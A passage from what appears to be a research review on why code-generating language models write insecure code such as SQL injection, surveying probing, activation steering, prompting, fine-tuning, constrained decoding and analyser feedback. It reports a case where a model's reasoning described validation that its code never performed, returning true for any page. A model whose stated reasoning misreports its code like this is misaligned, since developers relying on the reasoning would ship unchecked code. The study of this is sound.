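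The secure prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about matters such as validation and memory safety from 7.1% to 18.1%. The code changed too. The share of functions containing a recognisable check rose from 23% to 39%. But many of the checks that the models described never appeared:

| Prompt | Reasoning mentions a check | Reasoning mentions no check |
|---|---|---|
| General | 33.5% of functions contain one | 12.9% contain one |
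| Secure | 49.9% contain one | 16.7% contain one |

In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named two libraries to use. The function contained only comments and `return true`, so it would approve any page.

With the secure prompt, a function was three times as likely to contain a check if the reasoning mentioned one. But if the measurements are right, a developer who relied on the reasoning would still be wrong about half the time.

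This part of the analysis is fairly crude. A program searched the reasoning for words such as "ensure" and "null", and the code for patterns such as a comparison that leads to an error. A sentence like "ensure the total is returned" could count as mentioning a check. The code might also contain a different check from the one described, or the right check in a form the search missed. Mahmud and colleagues didn't verify the results by hand, so the figure of one half is only a rough estimate.

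The models were also poor programmers, so their missing checks are weak evidence about frontier models. More than a quarter of all the functions were empty or placeholders. At most 14% of any model's first attempts at a section compiled and had no placeholders, and the researchers didn't test whether that code worked. A model this weak may have left out a check because it couldn't write it, which fits the explanation that an unfamiliar or difficult task takes up a model's capacity.

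They also found that the secure prompt increased security-related reasoning by 9.8 points for requirements that concerned security and by 11.2 points for the others, a difference well within the margin of error. The models seem to have used more cautious wording for all the requirements, without picking out the ones where caution mattered. If a larger model did the same with a web application, it would discuss validation in every function and could still miss the one query that includes a sort order supplied by a visitor.

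Written reasoning isn't a direct record of how a model chose its code, so these results can't show whether the model lost track of the check or never planned to write it. Measuring the model's internal activity can address that question more directly.

### Whether any test uses the same language and library

To identify a combination failure in the psql script, a researcher would have to show that the model knows the rule about visitors' text, can write Bash, and knows how psql accepts a value. Patir's quiz tests only the first, and mostly in general terms. Its 218 OWASP rules aren't tied to a language, and its other rules cover only C and C++. It has no separate rules for BaxBench's languages (Python, JavaScript, PHP, Go, Ruby and Rust) or for a particular database driver.

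Each model therefore has one quiz score for all languages, so any difference in its gap between languages comes from the code. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's gap is 92 points in Rust, where it produced no working application, and about 50 in Python. Among its working applications, 62% were secure in Python, 60% in PHP and 89% in Ruby. Only about ten applications worked in each of PHP and Ruby, so those two figures are imprecise, but they show no sign that less familiar frameworks made the working applications less secure.

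The review tests match the language and library, because the model examines the program that contains the flaw. For the psql script, though, spotting the flaw would require less knowledge than repairing it. A model could see that `'$name'` lets a visitor change the query without knowing that the safe form is `:'name'`. A correct review would show that the model knew the rule and could apply it to Bash. But it might still fail to write the safe script because it doesn't know psql's notation, and that would not be a combination failure.

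None of these studies tests the same knowledge in both common and rare stacks. Sun's experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it uses C and C++, which are among the most familiar languages, and the models' errors varied with the quality of the surrounding code. That supports the explanation that insecure examples lead to insecure code, though here the examples were in the project rather than the training data.

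Researchers could add a review task to the crossed test described earlier, giving the model a safe script and an injectable one and asking it to pick the injectable one. If a model passed this task and the tests of the separate parts in both Bash and Python, but wrote injectable scripts much more often in Bash than in Python, it would be the first clear example of a model that can handle each part separately but fails to combine them.

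## Studies of what happens inside the model

When a coding agent writes a vulnerable query and then finds the flaw on review, its behaviour doesn't show whether it used its knowledge of such flaws while writing. Researchers can investigate by recording the numbers the network computes before it produces each token, or by altering those numbers and checking whether the code changes. Both methods require a copy of the model that the researchers can run themselves, so most of the models in these studies are open ones with 1 to 16 billion parameters, probably much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

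### How researchers read and change activations

A code model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer adds its results to the list, and the list that leaves the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. Each of its layers contains 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

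A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher runs secure and insecure programs through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict which programs are secure. If the probe also works on new programs, the activations contain information correlated with security. But the correlation may be incidental, for example if the secure programs tend to be longer, and even information about security itself may have no effect on the code the model writes.

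To find out whether it has an effect, the researcher has to intervene. One method is steering. The researcher averages the activations for the secure examples, subtracts the average for the insecure ones, and calls the result v. While the model writes new code, software adds a multiple of v to the activations a at layer ℓ:

aℓ ← aℓ + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push towards secure code, and a negative α pushes towards insecure code. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for secure code and (1, 2) for insecure code. Then v = (2, −1), and α = 0.5 changes the activations (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), halfway between the two averages.

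The other method, causal knockout, sets the output of one component, usually an attention head, to zero. If the model then becomes less likely to write the safe version, that component was helping to produce it.

### What probes find

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, probed eight models using C programs from before and after a security fix. They found the direction in which activations for vulnerable code differ from those for fixed code. In 87–88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the fixed version, compared with 50% by chance.

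A probe given only one program at a time did much worse. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random vulnerable program above a random secure one, was at best 0.648 (0.5 is chance). The two results are compatible because the vulnerable version can score higher in every pair even when no single cut-off separates vulnerable from fixed code. For example, the vulnerable and fixed versions might score 5.2 and 5.0 in one project, and 3.1 and 2.9 in another. A model writing a new query has no fixed version to compare it with, so the single-program result is probably more relevant to code generation.

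The probes were better at telling types of weakness apart, with a median AUROC of 0.877, but this may only be because code that builds a database query looks different from code that copies memory. Directions learned from other types of weakness worked less well on injection flaws, where they ranked 70–75% of pairs correctly.

A model's activations seem to contain more information about whether code is vulnerable than its answers reveal. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, a 2025 paper, reports that internal representations separated vulnerable from secure code more accurately than standard prompts did. The comparison somewhat favours the probe used to read those representations, since it learns from labelled examples of the task.

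These probes read finished code, so they can't show whether the model was already likely to make the mistake before it started. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) probed activations for the prompt, using three models and five programming languages. They found that changing a single character in a prompt could turn secure output into vulnerable output. Their probes partly predicted this, with a mean AUROC of 0.753 for missing validation or sanitisation and 0.674 for insecure choices such as a weak algorithm. Some of the risk can therefore be detected before the model writes any code, though a probe could get part of these scores just by recognising risky tasks.

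### Whether output format overrides security

Sandoval's *The Format-Reliability Gap* (2026) proposes an explanation for why models fail to apply what they have learned. It summarises his team's preprint, *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*. In this account, the model's early layers encode the risky pattern, but that signal has no effect in the middle of the network. At the final layer, the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted output outweighs the signal. Sandoval calls the gap between what the model has learned and the code it writes the format-reliability gap.

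His team then built a steering vector for each type of vulnerability and added it where the signal was being outweighed. In the best case, this reduced insecure output by 74%, with almost no extra computation and no retraining. That figure is a relative reduction, so it could describe a fall from 50% to 13% or from 4% to about 1%.

The summary doesn't name the models or tasks, or give a separate figure for SQL injection. Sandoval says general code quality didn't decline but gives no pass rate, which matters because broken programs can be mistaken for safe ones. He also doesn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same size, and any large enough disturbance can change a model's output. The 74% is therefore weak support for the explanation about format, even if the steering worked as reported.

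The security signal also weakened near the output in Melo's study, where the share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 87–88% to 70% at the last layer. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that signs of vulnerability become harder to detect near the output. But the last layer predicts the next token, and most tokens in a program, such as brackets and names, have no bearing on security. The signal might fade just as much when the model writes a safe query.

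The signal also weakened in Melo's models, which were only reading existing programs and had no answer to format. This suggests that fading at the last layer is normal. To show that formatting causes insecure code, researchers would have to keep the task the same, relax the format requirements, and check whether the code became safer.

Sandoval leaves open whether the single-layer result holds for other architectures and model sizes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, he adds that other unsafe behaviours may not be confined to one layer.

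### Knocking out attention heads

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, looked for the parts of the network that influence security, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs that the model had written, covering five weaknesses. They then gave the model both programs in a pair and measured its preference for the safe one:

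preference = L(safe program) − L(vulnerable program)

where L is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token. They knocked out one attention head at a time and recorded how much the preference changed.

A head's rank as a probe barely correlated with its effect when knocked out, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02 for each weakness. The researchers knocked out only the 256 best-probing heads out of 1,024, which would weaken any correlation, but among those, the head with the largest effect for each weakness ranked no higher than 64th as a probe.

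For cross-site scripting, steering the attention heads chosen by knockout lowered the vulnerability rate by 37 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the heads with the best probe scores.

The second method often damaged the code, however. For path traversal, it lowered the vulnerability rate by 6 points but reduced the share of correct programs from 73% to 54%. Yan and Yao therefore calculated a second direction from pairs of safe programs in which only one was correct, and added it at the heads that most affected correctness. The table shows the results with both directions:

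| Weakness | Vulnerable before | Vulnerable after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Poor certificate checking | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 94.1% |

On average, the vulnerability rate fell by 26 points and correctness rose by 7.5, but most of the improvement came from two weaknesses. With Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, the same method lowered the vulnerability rate for four weaknesses and left the rate for certificate checking unchanged.

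These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the steering strength and number of heads using the test prompts, and most weaknesses had only 51 of those. When they chose the settings on separate examples, steering still improved the combined score for four of the five weaknesses. They report that random directions and randomly chosen heads didn't reduce vulnerabilities, but they give no figures for these controls.

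The combined score is also flawed because it multiplies the share of correct programs by the share with no detected vulnerability, which assumes that the two are independent. If half the programs are correct and half are safe, the score is 25%, but the share that are both could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Secure-pass@1 would measure that share directly. The flaw doesn't affect the deserialisation score after steering, because CodeQL found no vulnerable programs.

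This is good evidence that changing activations can make a model write safer code, but not that the model ordinarily uses the same direction to decide what to write. Yan and Yao also tried adding a list of security pitfalls to the prompt. Where the list prevented a flaw, it changed the activations of the most influential head in a direction almost exactly perpendicular to their safety direction. Evidently, the list and the steering vector can prevent the same error in different ways.

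None of the five weaknesses was SQL injection. The closest comparison may be deserialisation, where 71% of the training pairs fixed the flaw by replacing one dangerous call with a safer one. Yan and Yao found that steering generally worked better when the fixes were more alike. Queries written for a single driver also have a uniform fix, so steering may work well on them. But a direction learned from queries for many drivers would average over several notations.

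### Steering a model away from SQL injection

A small independent experiment tested SQL injection directly, using Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The experimenter prepared 22 pairs of prompts, apparently all in Python. In each pair, one prompt led the model towards a parameterised query and the other towards a concatenated one. Some prompts showed several queries in the intended style. The experimenter used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the steering vector.

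The test used 18 unfinished functions in Python, C++, C#, JavaScript and PHP. Without steering, 33% of the completed functions were safe. Adding the vector at the last layer raised this to 83%, equivalent to going from 6 to 15 of the 18. A language model judged the results, and the experimenter checked the last-layer judgments by hand.

The experiment didn't measure whether the code worked. The judge had instructions to ignore syntax errors, and the experimenter found some both with and without steering. Steering left a factorial function and a function that greets a user intact, but two functions are too few to show that it does no harm.

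One C# example shows how a query can count as safe without being usable. The unsteered model pasted a department name into the SQL and passed the result to a method that C#'s `DataTable` class doesn't have. The steered version contained `WHERE Department =?` but broke off after a few lines without supplying the department name. SQL Server, which C# programs often use, also expects `@name` rather than `?`. When the experimenter doubled the steering strength, the model wrote `AND?` repeatedly.

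This suggests that the vector mostly made Phi-1.5 more likely to write question marks. After the last layer, the model only converts its activations into token probabilities, so adding the same vector there raises the probability of much the same tokens at every step. Making `?` more likely produces a safe query in Python's `sqlite3` but an error in many other places. Sandoval's repair at the final layer could work similarly, which is another reason its pass rates would be useful.

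The experimenter chose the late layers after finding that copying activations from safe prompts into unsafe ones had the largest effect there. But copying the last layer's activations at the final token almost completely determines the next token, so the effect would have been large whatever the model knew about security.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, give a SQL example that at first seems more convincing. They had Llama-3.1-8B complete a Flask page for buying stock, much like the one Pearce's team gave Copilot. When they subtracted the security direction, the model concatenated the username, stock name and quantity into an `INSERT` command. When they added the direction, the model used question-mark placeholders and passed the values separately.

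The two completions also insert different numbers of values, three in the unsafe one and four in the safe one. Neither lists the columns, so they can't both work with the same table. Steering changed the notation, but only a test against a real table would show whether the safe version worked.

### Whether a direction from one language works in another

Adding a direction that represents security in general should raise the probability of whatever form is safe in the language at hand, whereas adding one that represents a Python habit should raise the probability of Python's notation. The Bash script that queries PostgreSQL would be a good test of which kind a direction is, because a general one would favour `:'name'` and a habit tied to `sqlite3` would favour `?`, which causes a syntax error in psql. None of the studies tested a stack this unusual. Melo's work covers only C, and Yan and Yao's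 covers only Python.

Wendlinger's team did test a direction from one language in others. They took the direction from 50 pairs of Python programs and used it to steer four models on CWEval, which covers Python and four other languages:

| Model | Working before | Working after | Working and secure before | Working and secure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3% | 37.2% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
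| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 42.2% | 41.2% | 16.8% | 20.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 40.5% | 38.9% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 39.9% | 17.0% | 18.9% |

The share of working, secure programs rose by 1 to 3 points, with little loss of working code. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* also found that steering needn't reduce correctness, since it improved Qwen2.5-Coder's security ratio by 8.9% and its results on a standard programming test by 2.1%.

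The CWEval scores combine all five languages, so they don't show whether the Python direction helped with the other four. If a fifth of the tasks were in Python, an improvement of 15 points on those alone would raise the combined score by 3 points. The Phi-1.5 experiment has the same limitation, and its C# example looks more like a pattern used in the wrong place than a general representation of security.

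Wendlinger and colleagues also compared security directions taken separately from three languages, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Across five models, the similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 between Python and C or C++, and from 0.58 to 0.88 between Python and Java. The similarity between the directions for security and correct functioning in Python was much lower, from 0.02 to 0.44, so the security directions don't just represent good code.

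This is the best evidence for a security signal shared between languages, but it comes from a test in which the model chose between programs rather than writing one. The researchers showed the model a vulnerable program and its corrected version, labelled A and B, and recorded the activations at the letter of the answer. Choosing the secure program may involve much the same judgement in Python and Java, even if writing one requires recalling different notation for each language. Adding the direction in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B changed many of these choices, and it was easier to push the model towards the vulnerable program than towards the secure one.

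## Trials of prompts, training, constrained output and feedback

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which users of a commercial model don't have. They can change the prompt, or check the code with another program and have the model revise it. Whoever runs the model can also restrict its output or train it further. These remedies act on different causes, so their successes and failures are also evidence about why models write injectable queries.

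Patir and colleagues compared several remedies on the same two benchmarks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote one program for each of CWEval's 119 tasks and BaxBench's 392 tasks, with no help, with a general security reminder, with self-criticism, and with the tools of a coding agent. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Benchmark and remedy | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
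|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, none | 72 | 29 | 18 |
| CWEval, reminder | 86 | 12 | 21 |
| CWEval, self-criticism | 68 | 3 | 48 |
| CWEval, agent tools | 109 | 6 | 4 |
| BaxBench, none | 134 | 72 | 186 |
| BaxBench, reminder | 150 | 61 | 181 |
| BaxBench, self-criticism | 120 | 31 | 241 |
| BaxBench, agent tools | 164 | 64 | 164 |

### Reminders and self-criticism

The reminder raised secure-pass@1 on CWEval from 60.5% to 72.3%. It removed more than half of the working but insecure programs and broke few others. In a task-by-task comparison, 20 programs went from failing the security test to passing it, and 6 went from passing to failing (p = 0.009). Most of the gains came from tasks where the original program already worked, as we would expect if the model could already write the defence but left it out because the prompt did not ask for it.

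On BaxBench, the same reminder reduced the number of working but insecure programs only from 72 to 61. A web application has more places where something can go wrong, and a general reminder doesn't identify them. This result is consistent with BaxBench's own trial of prompts, in which naming the weakness helped much more than a general reminder.

In self-criticism, the model writes a program, looks for security problems in it, and rewrites it. Afterwards, only 3 of the 71 working CWEval programs were insecure, but the number of broken programs rose from 18 to 48. Self-criticism therefore produced slightly fewer programs that were both working and secure than using no remedy, although a security score that counted only working programs would show a large improvement.

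Some of the broken programs contained sensible security measures. One task required the output of `ls -1`, a command that lists the files in a folder. Qwen2.5-14B's revised program read the folder directly instead of starting a shell. This prevented command injection, but the program failed the functional test. In another task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced the required encryption mode, CBC, with a newer one, GCM, and the test could no longer decrypt the result. A similar mistake with SQL would be to replace a project's database driver to get parameterised queries, breaking every other query that used the old driver.

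Self-criticism doesn't always reduce the number of working programs. On BaxBench, it raised Qwen's count of working applications from 50 to 53, and the number that were also secure from 15 to 29. It may also remove SQL injection from simple pages. In Cocenzo and Bento's study, the injections that analysers had reported in ChatGPT's JavaScript were gone after the model revised its code, but the study didn't test whether the revised programs worked.

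### Naming the rule

A prompt can also state the specific rules a task requires. When Patir's team tried this, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 percentage points, averaged over the two benchmarks. But fewer programs worked, so the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell by 1.1 points. Stating the rules evidently led to more attempts to follow them, some of which failed.

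A rule such as "validate all input" leaves the model to work out what to validate and how. Patir and colleagues recommend giving the model the exact safe form for the specific sink. For the Bash script, that would mean showing it a here-document containing `:'name'`, a notation it may not have learned.

SecCoder and RESCUE automatically find relevant rules or safe examples and add them to the prompt. This could suit unusual combinations particularly well, because the system needs to find only one good example, whereas a model usually needs to see many in training. However, someone must already have written that example, and researchers have mostly tested such systems with static analysers, so it's unclear how many of the resulting programs work.

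### Why trials of reminders disagree

Blain and Noiseux found that security instructions hardly helped. They gave 50 prompts to each of five models, first without the instructions and then with them. The average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of 10 programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B got worse by 2, or one program. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models' insecure coding patterns come from training and that instructions don't override them.

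The choice of tasks may explain much of this result. Many of the programs allocated memory in C, and the rate for those hardly changed even though the instructions mentioned integer overflow. Some of these programs may not have been vulnerable, because the researchers' analyser assumes 32-bit arithmetic. The trial included some SQL tasks, but its results don't show separately how the instructions affected them.

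A much larger trial, by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Poster*, found a much greater benefit. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine languages, including Bash, PHP and SQL. The second prompt in each pair added security guidance to the first. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each prompt five times, and experts judged the code with the help of analysers and GPT-5. The guidance reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model.

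In the published example, the first prompt already asks for secure code, and the second adds a list of risks, such as command injection. If the other pairs are similar, the trial mainly measures the benefit of naming the risks, not of a general reminder, which would explain why the effect is so much larger than in Blain and Noiseux's trial. But the researchers didn't report whether the programs worked, so some of the benefit could come from broken or incomplete code. They also didn't report separate results for Bash or any other language.

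The same trial counts regressions, meaning pairs in which the first answer was secure and the second vulnerable. These reached 19% where the requested function, such as turning off certificate checking, conflicted with good security practice. The net gain in this group was only 12 percentage points.

Chance could account for many of these regressions. If the published figures are all averages for the group, 52% of the answers were vulnerable before the guidance and 40% after it. The model wrote the two answers in each pair independently. If the security of one were unrelated to the security of the other, about 19% of pairs (48% × 40%) would go from secure to vulnerable even if the guidance did no harm. Answers to the same task usually resemble each other, so chance alone would probably produce fewer regressions, but the observed regressions are still weak evidence that the guidance made secure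 code worse.

### How much the wording matters

The clearest comparison of prompt wordings on common web stacks is in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), by Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues. They gave five models ten unfinished programs in each of four languages, then tried to improve the results with three kinds of prompt. The first showed the model an insecure program and told it not to write code like that. The second listed security precautions. The third had the model write its own instructions for secure coding and then follow them.

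With GPT-5, these prompts reduced the total severity of the weaknesses found by 8.5%, 49.8% and 65.3% respectively. They ranked in the same order for the other four models. In JavaScript, showing insecure code increased the number of programs with a weakness by an average of 5.6%. A model may imitate an example even when the prompt labels it as bad.

SQL injection was much easier to remove. The task was the page that deletes an address from a mailing list, written with Flask, Express, Java servlets or Go's net/http. For four of the five models, each of the three prompts eliminated every SQL injection the researchers had found, but for GPT-5 at least one prompt did not. The published example of the list of precautions gives only general advice, such as validating input and using up-to-date methods, and doesn't mention SQL. So these models could evidently already write the safe query and needed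 little more than a hint. However, the researchers didn't run the programs, and none of the four stacks is rare.

The benefit for other weaknesses varied greatly by language. When the models wrote their own instructions, the number of programs with a weakness fell by 75% in Python, 62% in Go, 30% in JavaScript and 19% in Java. Java is very common, so rarity can't explain this order. CodeQL's rules differ between languages, and many Java and JavaScript alerts were for passing on unvalidated input, which the prompts seldom fixed.

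Some attempted fixes introduced new flaws. Models told to clean user input often wrote regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Some were so inefficient that an attacker could keep the server busy with a carefully chosen input.

Security reminders can also make models worse at ordinary programming. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems that don't test security, adding a security instruction lowered o4-mini's score from 73.1% to 69.0%. This is a reason to be careful about putting the same instruction in front of every request.

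### Early attempts to train models

Training could make secure code the default, so developers wouldn't need to think of the right prompt. SVEN, an early attempt from 2023, leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns short sequences of vectors that influence every layer. It trains these vectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, rewarding secure code while trying to preserve the model's ability to write working programs.

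SVEN's security score fell by more than half when Fu, Baker and colleagues also required its programs to work. SafeCoder, from 2024, changes the model's weights by training on security examples mixed with ordinary instructions and answers, partly to avoid such a loss.

Patir and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained with SafeCoder. On CWEval, it wrote 48 working, secure programs, one fewer than the original model. On BaxBench, the number of working, secure applications rose from 15 to 33, but the number of working, insecure ones fell only from 35 to 34. Most of the improvement came from applications that were previously broken. That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the model became much better at applying security rules.

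Another version of the same model, PurpCodeRL, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about explicit security rules. It did worse than the original on CWEval, with 36 working, secure programs instead of 49, and only slightly better on BaxBench, with 18 instead of 15. Its training also rewarded it for refusing dangerous requests, which doesn't necessarily teach a model to write secure code.

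A small test by Tessa and colleagues suggests that SafeCoder's training doesn't depend entirely on familiar wording. When they rewrote one command-injection prompt as a student's question, SafeCoder's security score, measured by CodeQL, fell only from 89.0% to 86.3%. One reworded prompt isn't enough to establish how robust the training is, and the test didn't measure whether the programs worked.

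### Training on cleaner code

If models write injectable queries mainly because their training data contain so many, further training on clean code should help. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, collected about 150,000 Python files from GitHub. Code analysers found 42,753 vulnerabilities, 15% of them SQL injections. They removed or repaired the vulnerable files, partly by hand, and used the remaining 140,668 to train eight older models with seven methods that each adjust only a small number of parameters.

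The best method was to train a few vectors and put them in front of the prompt. For CodeGen2, a model with 16 billion parameters, this raised the share of secure programs from 67.28% to 80.86%. Choosing tokens more randomly raised it to 87.65%, which suggests that the model could produce safe forms but gave them a lower probability than unsafe ones.

Two of the methods reduced SQL injection and command injection by 92%, but were less effective against path traversal and hard-coded passwords. This fits the idea that clean examples can teach a standard pattern, such as a parameterised query, more easily than judgement about context. Lee and colleagues report that the findings also hold for Java. But the models are much older than current ones, and the experiment doesn't include a language in which safe queries are rare.

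Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also trained four of their models, and this worked better than any of their prompts. It reduced the total severity of weaknesses by 76% to 83% and eliminated the SQL injections. But the training examples were secure completions of the same ten unfinished programs used in the test. A model could get the same result by memorising them, so these figures don't show whether the training would help with other programs or languages.

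### SecPI and the habit of looking for weaknesses

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) report more informative tests in *SecPI*. Their method trains a reasoning model to look for possible weaknesses without being told to. They started with an existing collection of Python problems and had a language model pick out 1,327 whose solutions might contain a vulnerability.

The researchers then prompted another model, DeepSeek R1, to solve each problem by listing the weaknesses that might apply, drafting the code, checking the draft and revising it. Finally, they trained other models on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and code but left the security instructions out of the prompts, so these models learned to produce this kind of reasoning in response to an ordinary request. The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters.

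QwQ 32B improved the most. Its secure-pass@1 rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, but only from about 18% to 22.0% on BaxBench. (The paper gives the earlier BaxBench score as 18.2% in its summary and 18.4% in its results.) The three other models gained between 7.2 and 8.4 points on CWEval and about 2 points on BaxBench.

Wang's team also report the share of working programs that were secure, from which we can estimate how many programs worked. For example, 48.2% divided by 57.5% gives 83.8%. The estimates for QwQ are:

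| Benchmark | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, before training | 83.8% | 48.2% | 35.6% |
| CWEval, after training | 71.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| BaxBench, before training | 28.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| BaxBench, after training | 26.1% | 22.0% | 4.1% |

On CWEval, the training removed about three quarters of the programs that worked but were insecure, but nearly half of that reduction came from fewer programs working. By the same calculation, the share of working programs fell less for each of the other models, by about 5 to 11 points. The researchers say that the training preserved function well, which is true on LiveCodeBench for two of the four models but not on these security tasks.

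The low share of working applications also explains the small gain on BaxBench more simply than a failure to transfer does. Only about 29% of QwQ's applications worked before the security training, so even making all of those secure would have added only about 10 points. To reach that rate, the researchers had first trained the models on 6,776 backend tasks covering 14 frameworks, so the test doesn't show what security training does for a framework that the model has barely seen.

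Prompting alone produced most of the CWEval gain from training. The original QwQ scored 60.7% when given the detailed instructions that DeepSeek had used, compared with 54.1% with a generic reminder and 62.2% after training. The wording also mattered for Qwen 32B-D, whose score fell from 46.9% to 41.8% with the generic reminder but rose to 48.1% with the detailed instructions. The main advantage of training is that developers don't have to supply these instructions.

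### Whether the training carries over

All the security examples in SecPI were in Python, so Wang and colleagues could test whether the training helped with CWEval's other languages, which are C, C++, JavaScript and Go:

| Model | Gain in secure-pass@1, all languages | Gain without Python |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 14.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Qwen 32B-D | 7.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Qwen 14B-D | 7.5 points | 6.1 points |
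| Llama 70B-D | 8.4 points | 4.5 points |

All four models improved in languages absent from the security training. This is better evidence of transfer than the steering experiment on CWEval, which didn't separate Python from the other languages. But three of the models gained less outside Python. If about a fifth of the tasks are in Python, Llama gained roughly 24 points there, about five times its gain in the other languages.

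The Python examples couldn't have taught the models the safe call in Go or C. The models must already have known it, or been able to work it out, and the training made them use it more often. This is evidence that a lack of examples combining the language with the technique wasn't the main cause of the failures that the training fixed. It could still explain failures in R or Bash, where the models may not know the safe form at all.

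In another test, the researchers held out types of weakness instead of languages. They trained QwQ only on problems about injection and similar flaws and tested it on memory safety, and vice versa. Security improved in both cases, so training on memory problems made the model better at preventing injection.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the published table contains an error. It lists 89.3% of all programs in the injection test as both working and secure, but only 68.8% of the working programs as secure. The first figure can't be larger than the second. The table for the other direction has the same problem, and its gain of 8.9 points appears as 9.9 in the paper's summary. The rows may have been swapped, but that wouldn't explain every discrepancy.

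The two sets of training problems may also be less separate than they appear. The researchers excluded every problem associated with a weakness in the other group, but DeepSeek was instructed to consider possible weaknesses in general, so it could still have mentioned injection and ruled it out when reasoning about a memory problem.

Two further experiments suggest that the training teaches a habit more than a set of facts. One used practical programming problems that a filter had classified as having no security risk. QwQ's secure-pass@1 still rose by 7.6 points, and the share of its working programs that were secure rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for the security problems. The other used short competition problems, which were much less useful and slightly lowered secure-pass@1. Realistic problems seem to give a model practice in considering what could go wrong, even when they carry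 no security risk.

In the other experiment, the researchers told the teacher model which weaknesses applied to each problem. This prompt got the most secure code from an untrained model, but training a student model on the resulting answers worked much less well than training it on answers in which the teacher had to find the weaknesses itself. If the example reasoning starts by naming the weakness, the student gets no practice in finding it. This also helps explain why models do well on quizzes that mention the relevant rule but don't apply it in the programs they write.

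For the script that queries PostgreSQL, such training should make a model more likely to notice the risk of injection. It wouldn't necessarily teach the model to write `:'name'`, or to use a here-document instead of `-c`. The result might be fewer injectable scripts but more that fail with a syntax error. Nobody has yet tested SecPI on a combination like this.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding restricts which tokens a model may produce, so it can enforce a rule even if the model doesn't know it. At each step, the software removes the forbidden tokens and increases the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. In symbols, the new probability of an allowed token x is

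p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y)

where the sum covers all allowed tokens y.

Suppose a model is writing a query for Python's `sqlite3` and has reached `WHERE name =`. It gives a quotation mark a probability of 70%, `?` 20% and `%s` 10%. If a rule forbids the quotation mark, the probability of `?` rises to 67% and that of `%s` to 33%. The model can no longer begin the usual injectable string, but a third of the time it will write `%s`, which causes an error in `sqlite3`. A better rule would allow only `?`, but its author would have to know which driver the program uses.

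Fu, Baker and colleagues found that constraining a model's output could produce better results than SVEN's kind of training, without special training data, according to Patir and colleagues. A later system, SCodeGen, combines several constraints with little loss of speed. These results are attractive for rules that can be written as patterns in the text, but Tessa and colleagues point out that checking individual tokens can't establish what a program means.

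SQL injection shows why this matters. A rule might forbid joining strings inside a call to `execute`, but this program joins them one line earlier:

```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cur.execute(query)
```

Forbidding all SQL built by joining strings would catch this, but it would also reject code for a sortable table that safely inserts a column name from an allow-list. To tell these cases apart, the software has to follow the value through the program, as a taint analyser does, while the program is still incomplete.

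Constraints can supply notation that a model has never learned, so they are more promising than reminders for some rare combinations. But they have to cover every part of the safe form. If a rule forces the model to write `:'name'` but still allows psql's `-c` option, the script will stop with a syntax error. Writing such rules for every language and driver is much the same work as writing rules for a static analyser, so rare stacks will probably get them last.

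### Feedback from analysers and attacks

Other systems check a program after the model finishes it and send the results back for another attempt. The feedback can be an analyser's warning, a failed functional test or a successful attack. Patir and colleagues describe AutoSafeCoder, which combines a static analyser with fuzzing (running a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it fails). Another system, SCGAgent, uses secure-coding guidelines and tests that the model writes for itself, and lets a model without written reasoning compete with reasoning models.

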